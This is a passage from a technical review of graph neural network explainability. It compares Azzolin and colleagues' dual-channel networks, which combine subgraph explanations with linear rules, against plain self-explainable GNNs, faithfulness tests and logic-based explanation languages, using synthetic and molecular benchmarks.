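- If no weight is negative, adding nodes never turns a "yes" into a "no". A colour with a positive weight w reaches the threshold on its own with about −b/w nodes, so the minimal graphs have a bounded size and the rule is existential. An example is "at least two red nodes".
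- If no weight is positive, the same argument applies to the "no" answers, so the rule is universal. An example is "at most twelve nodes".
- If one colour has a positive weight and another a negative one, no first-order sentence defines the rule. Once both colours have enough nodes, Duplicator wins the game from the section on global properties whatever the exact numbers are, but the rule's answer still depends on which colour dominates.

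A small third network combines the two channels and learns a relevance score for each of its inputs. A sigmoid output rises with the number of red nodes, so it contains more information than a "yes" or "no". The third network could use this information to apply a different threshold from the one in the displayed rule. To prevent this, Azzolin and colleagues make the sigmoid steeper during training, which pushes its outputs towards 0 or 1.

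### Three synthetic tasks

In RedBlueNodes, every graph has 10 to 100 nodes, each red or blue, and the label indicates whether there are at least as many red nodes as blue. This property is the negation of "more blue than red", so first-order logic cannot express it.

In TopoFeature, nodes are red or uncoloured, and a graph is positive if it has at least two red nodes and a cycle attached to its random base graph. The paper does not give the cycle's length. If the length is fixed, the property is existential. If any cycle counts, no first-order sentence defines the property, but it is still preserved when the graph is extended. In both cases, minimal explanations are prime implicant explanations. A cycle and two red nodes with their colours would fully justify a positive label, so TopoFeature does not test the theoretical limit of subgraph explanations.

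GOODMotif has three classes. Each graph consists of a base (a ladder, a tree or a wheel) and an attached motif (a house, a five-node cycle or a shape called a crane). Containing any one of these motifs is an existential property. But the label refers to the attached motif, and a wheel with at least four rim nodes already contains a house and a five-cycle as ordinary subgraphs.

The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over ten random splits. GIN is a standard GNN without explanations, GSAT was introduced earlier, and SMGNN combines GSAT's extractor with GISST's penalty.

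| | RedBlueNodes | TopoFeature | GOODMotif |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 99 | 96 | 93 |
| GSAT alone | 99 | 99 | 93 |
| GSAT with two channels | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| – without the subgraph channel | 100 | 50 | 34 |
| – without the rule channel | 50 | 60 | 93 |
| SMGNN alone | 99 | 95 | 93 |
| SMGNN with two channels | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| – without the subgraph channel | 99 | 50 | 34 |
| – without the rule channel | 50 | 50 | 93 |
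| Channels in use | rule | both | subgraph |

The networks used the expected channels. On RedBlueNodes, the rule received relevance scores of 0.98 (GSAT) and 0.95 (SMGNN), out of a total of 1. Ablations that set one channel's output to zero in the trained network confirm this. Removing an unused channel lowers accuracy by at most one point, and removing the only channel in use reduces it to chance.

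An accuracy of 50% in the TopoFeature ablation does not show how much of the task the remaining channel could solve. The task has the form "A and B", so a network that has learned it will answer "no" to every graph if either input is zero, and this is right half the time if the labels are balanced. GSAT without any rule channel reached 99%.

Without the second channel, accuracy was already close to its maximum on two of the tasks, so the channel mainly improves the explanations. On RedBlueNodes, the learned weights for red and blue were equal and opposite in the two runs that the paper plots, which gives the correct rule, "red ≥ blue". On TopoFeature, the average threshold was 1.23 red nodes, which means "at least two" because nodes come in whole numbers.

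Whether SMGNN learned this threshold depended on how it combined the channels. Without the steeper sigmoid, its accuracy on TopoFeature was still 95%, but the average threshold was 0.17 with a standard deviation of 1.47, so the displayed rule was usually wrong. An ordinary neural network as the combiner reached 99% accuracy but gave no relevance scores, and a linear combiner reached only 79%.

The short rule also omits something. In one run, the full rule was

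0.89 · (red nodes) − 0.001 · (uncoloured nodes) − 1.3 ≥ 0.

With two red nodes, the left side becomes negative once there are more than about 480 uncoloured nodes, or about 375 in a second run. These limits are rough because the published weights are rounded. The largest graphs in the experiments have 250 nodes, so the omission does no harm there, but "at least two red nodes" does not describe these networks on graphs of every size.

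### What the plain networks highlighted

On RedBlueNodes, GSAT without a rule channel gave most edges a score close to 0.3, the baseline r in its training penalty, so in effect it selected no subgraph. SMGNN's scores were also too close together to single one out, and Azzolin and colleagues found no clear pattern in either network's explanations.

GSAT's behaviour departs from the theorem that its loss favours minimal explanations, probably because the theorem treats edges with a baseline score as absent, while the trained network's classifier still receives them. The paper does not discuss this. The readout weights each node's vector by the average score of its edges, so if every edge has a score of 0.3, it returns 0.3 times the ordinary sums, which does not change which colour has the larger total. The network can thus classify the whole graph correctly with almost no penalty, whereas selecting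 even one edge would increase the penalty.

For TopoFeature, the paper shows explanations from only one plain SMGNN. They highlighted the cycle but not the red nodes, so a reader would conclude that the network only detects cycles. With a rule channel, SMGNN again highlighted the cycle, but far fewer edges outside it, and the rule supplied the missing condition.

### Larger graphs and different base graphs

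A network that has learned the actual property should also work on graphs unlike its training graphs. For RedBlueNodes and TopoFeature, the first shifted test set contains larger graphs, with up to 250 nodes. The second replaces the Barabási–Albert base graphs with Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being joined. For GOODMotif, both shifted sets use different base graphs but keep the motifs. Each cell gives the accuracy on the first and second shifted sets.

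| | RedBlueNodes | TopoFeature | GOODMotif |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 94, 87 | 61, 61 | 63, 64 |
| GSAT alone | 98, 98 | 81, 87 | 67, 57 |
| GSAT with two channels | 100, 100 | 87, 86 | 72, 49 |
| SMGNN alone | 97, 85 | 55, 75 | 65, 62 |
| SMGNN with two channels | 99, 100 | 93, 98 | 82, 43 |

The near-perfect results on RedBlueNodes are unsurprising, because an inequality between two counts works equally well for ten nodes and for 250, and does not depend on the edges. On TopoFeature, the rule channel raised SMGNN's accuracy on larger graphs from 55 to 93%. The evidence that it helped GSAT is weaker. GSAT's accuracy on larger graphs rose from 81 to 87%, but the standard deviations are 8 and 13 points, and its accuracy on the second set fell by one point.

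On GOODMotif, the second channel raised accuracy on the first shifted set but lowered it on the second, where SMGNN fell from 62% to 43% and GSAT from 57% to 49%. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Azzolin and colleagues attribute this to the general instability of networks trained without special measures for shifted data. That may be right, but it does not explain why both networks lost accuracy on the same set. The rule channel had almost no relevance on this task, so the rule is not an obvious cause.

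All five networks reached 93% on the original bases but did much worse on the new ones. The motifs had not changed, so a network that tested for the motifs themselves would have done equally well on both. As an earlier section showed, no message-passing GNN can test exactly for a house or a five-cycle. The 93% must therefore come partly from other features that occur with the motifs on the original bases, such as how many neighbours the nodes have.

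### Explanations compared with random ones

Azzolin and colleagues also measured whether the explanations were more faithful than random ones. They shuffled the edge scores, computed the faithfulness of the resulting explanation, and divided it by the faithfulness of the original. A ratio near 0 is good, and a ratio of 1 means the original explanation is no more faithful than a random one.

| | TopoFeature | GOODMotif |
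|---|---|---|
| GSAT alone | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.78 ± 0.08 |
| GSAT with two channels | 0.39 ± 0.43 | 0.69 ± 0.11 |
| SMGNN alone | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| SMGNN with two channels | 0.04 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

SMGNN improved greatly on TopoFeature. GSAT's average hardly changed, but its results varied widely across the three versions of the test, which delete 1%, 5% or 10% of the graph. Its ratios were 1.00, 0.05 and 0.12 with the dual channel, compared with 0.50, 0.27 and 0.48 without it. The paper suggests that deleting 1% may be too little to change any prediction. This is plausible, since 1% of a graph with fewer than a hundred edges is less than one edge.

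The most surprising result is the ratio of 1.00 for SMGNN on GOODMotif. This task has the best theoretical case for subgraph explanations, and the network labels 93% of the graphs correctly, but its explanations are no more faithful than shuffled ones. Repeated motifs don't obviously account for this, because each graph has only one attached motif.

### Real data, and a rule about molecule size

On the five real datasets, the second channel changed the scores by at most two points. The results for GSAT are typical.

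| Dataset | Task | Measure | Alone | Two channels | Channel in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | activity of compounds against HIV | F1 | 97 | 99 | rule |
| MUTAG | mutagenic effect of molecules | accuracy | 79 | 79 | subgraph |
| BBBP | passage of molecules through a barrier | AUC | 66 | 65 | subgraph, in 9 of 10 runs |
| Graph-SST2 | sentiment of sentences | accuracy | 86 | 87 | rule |
| MNIST75sp | handwritten digits | accuracy | 94 | 94 | subgraph |

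(F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive graphs found. AUC is the chance that a random positive graph gets a higher score than a random negative one.)

On AIDS and Graph-SST2, a weighted sum of node features does as well as a network that uses the edges. Good accuracy on these datasets therefore does not show that a network uses the graph's structure, and a subgraph explanation may suggest that edges matter when the task does not require them.

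The rule for AIDS was accurate but hard to read, because it gave substantial weights to many kinds of atoms. Pluska and colleagues had already found that a GNN could solve this dataset perfectly by counting atoms. A linear rule on 38 atom types can express the number of atoms only by giving all 38 counts the same weight. Azzolin and colleagues therefore gave every atom an extra feature with the value 1, so that summing it gives the number of atoms. They also increased the penalty on the weights of both channels.

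The dual-channel networks then found that one class consists of the molecules with at most about 13 atoms. The average thresholds were 12.7 for GISST, 13.6 for GSAT and 13.9 for SMGNN. The average for SMGNN is slightly misleading. Of its nine runs, six have thresholds between 12.0 and 12.6, which all mean "at most 12 atoms", and one has a threshold of 22. But the last of these rules also gives negative weights to three atom types. A molecule made only of one of these types passes if it has at most 11, 12 or 13 atoms, depending on the type, so in practice this rule is probably close to the others. (This calculation uses the published weights and is not from the paper.)

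"At most 12 atoms" is a universal property, since it means that any 13 choices of a node include a repeat. As with other universal properties, a single atom counts as an explanation when we delete only nodes, which is no use to a chemist. The list of forbidden induced subgraphs is just as unhelpful, because it contains every graph with 13 nodes, and there are about 50 trillion of these even without colours. The inequality is clearly the better explanation. One run of GSAT on the original AIDS data reached a perfect F1 score, probably by counting atoms, but Azzolin and colleagues could not tell from its subgraphs which rule it used.

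With the strong penalties, the plain self-explainable networks reached F1 scores of only 68 to 70, against 99 for all three dual-channel versions. This gap looks larger than it should for two reasons. First, the same plain networks scored 97 on the original data with ordinary penalties, so the low scores show that strong sparsity hurts them, not that the task is too hard. Second, the averages for the dual-channel networks include only the runs in which they chose the rule, which leaves out one of ten runs for GISST, two for GSAT and one for SMGNN.

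### Accurate networks with unrelated explanations

In their 2026 paper, Azzolin and colleagues call explanations "degenerate" when they are unrelated to the network's decision, like the green and violet nodes in the earlier example. They also note that two equally accurate networks can use the same nodes in opposite ways, with one showing the violet node for a positive label and the other for a negative label. A reader who takes the violet node as evidence for a positive label would be misled by the first network, and the second would contradict that reading.

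Researchers hope that faithfulness tests can detect these explanations. Azzolin and colleagues measured how often various tests reject explanations known to be degenerate, so the ideal rate is 100%. They used digits, molecules, sentences, and the red and blue graphs from the example. The explanations were irrelevant parts of the input, such as background pixels or punctuation marks. The ranges cover the networks GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. DIR always keeps a fixed share of the graph.

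| What the test changes | Red and blue | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the rest of the graph | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Deletes random edges from the rest | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Replaces the rest with that of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Deletes the explanation | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Deletes random edges from the explanation (two tests) | – | 44–75% | 53–65% | – |
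| Changes both parts according to their scores | 5–50% | 91–95% | 55–69% | 23–42% |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

A test that works on one dataset can fail almost completely on another. Replacing the rest of the graph exposed 99% of the degenerate explanations for digits and molecules, but at most 3% for the red and blue graphs. The Extension Sufficiency Test is the most reliable overall, but it missed about half of the degenerate explanations for the red and blue graphs and between 38 and 51% of those for sentences.

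The task is probably harder on these two datasets because their irrelevant nodes have no edges and deleting edges elsewhere does not change which colour is more frequent, though the paper does not give this reason. There are therefore no irrelevant edges to delete from the explanation, which accounts for the dashes in the table. Deleting edges may not change the sentiment of a sentence either, since the rule channel could predict it on Graph-SST2 without any edges.

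The rates only show how often a test rejects bad explanations. A test that rejected every explanation would score 100%, so anyone choosing a test also needs to know how often it rejects good ones.

### Formulas for a whole classifier

The rule channel is part of the network and is trained with it. Other methods look for a formula that approximates an already trained GNN. In *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Ragno (2025) names two of these as the state of the art: GraphTrail, which translates a GNN's predictions into logical rules, and a method by Azzolin and colleagues (2023), which combines learned concepts with logical connectives. Ragno's own approach uses a "transparent explainable logic layer" both to approximate a trained GNN and to build self-explainable ones.

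The language of a formula determines what it can explain. Both methods that Ragno names combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". If each concept is the presence of a small motif, the formula combines existential and universal properties, so it can express "there is a triangle but no five-clique". This goes beyond what a subgraph can show, because the formula can express that a motif is absent.

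But no such formula can express "every node has a neighbour" (the argument here is not from the papers). If every motif in the formula has at most k nodes, the formula gives the same label to a graph of k disjoint edges and to that graph plus one node without neighbours, although only the first graph has the property. This is because any k or fewer nodes of the second graph form whole edges and single nodes, and the first graph has enough edges to contain the same pattern, with one end of a separate edge for each single node. Both graphs therefore contain the same motifs with at most k nodes. A formula can express the property if a concept may describe a node's complete neighbourhood, because the property is then "no node has an empty neighbourhood".

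Logical distillation, the method of Pluska and colleagues (2024), uses a language based on C2, the two-variable logic with counting described in the section on GNNs. This language has negation, both quantifiers and counting up to a fixed number, so it can express "every node has a neighbour" and "at most 12 atoms" (as "there are not at least 13 nodes"), but it cannot compare two numbers that both grow with the graph.

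Köhler and Heindorf (2024) use class expressions from a description logic called EL, which describe a node by its type and its neighbours. EL has "and" and "there is a neighbour such that", but no negation, no "for all" and no counting. This makes the expressions easy to read, but EL cannot express some simple motifs. For example, "a nitrogen atom with an oxygen neighbour and an oxygen neighbour" is true of a nitrogen atom with a single oxygen neighbour, because EL cannot require the two neighbours to be different. If the only relation is "is bonded to", EL cannot distinguish the nitrogen atom in an NO₂ group from one that has a single oxygen neighbour but is otherwise the same.

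The table compares these languages with the linear rule of the dual-channel networks. For EL, we ask whether the graph contains a node that fits the expression. (The comparison is not from the papers.)

| Property | Linear rule on colour counts | Motifs with "and", "or", "not" | C2 | EL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two red nodes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| At most 12 nodes | yes | yes, but only with huge lists | yes | no |
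| Contains a triangle | no | yes | no | no |
| Every node has a neighbour | no | no | yes | no |
| At least as many red nodes as blue | yes | no | no | no |

None of these languages expresses all five properties. If a method returns a formula that fits only approximately, the network may be using a property that the language cannot express. For instance, a C2 formula for "red ≥ blue" can be right on all graphs up to some size, but it has to list the possible counts, so it gets longer as that size grows.

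Fit is also hard to measure. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise existing rule-based methods for checking their formulas in a space of concepts that people cannot interpret, instead of on the subgraphs that users see. Suppose a method returns "concept 3 and not concept 7" and shows a typical subgraph for each concept. The formula may agree with the GNN on nearly every graph when a trained network decides which concepts are present. A chemist who has only the two pictures may disagree with the network about which concepts are present, so the measured agreement is weak evidence of how well the chemist could predict the GNN's answers. Geng and colleagues aim for "grounded" rules, which users can match to subgraphs.

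Longer formulas are also harder to read. Azzolin and colleagues report that the formulas from logical distillation and description logic are understandable only for simple datasets. Their own linear rules have a similar problem. The rule for the AIDS data became readable only after they added the right feature by hand, and they knew which feature to add because Pluska and colleagues had already found the answer. When nobody knows the answer, a linear rule over dozens of features may predict the labels well without showing what the property is.
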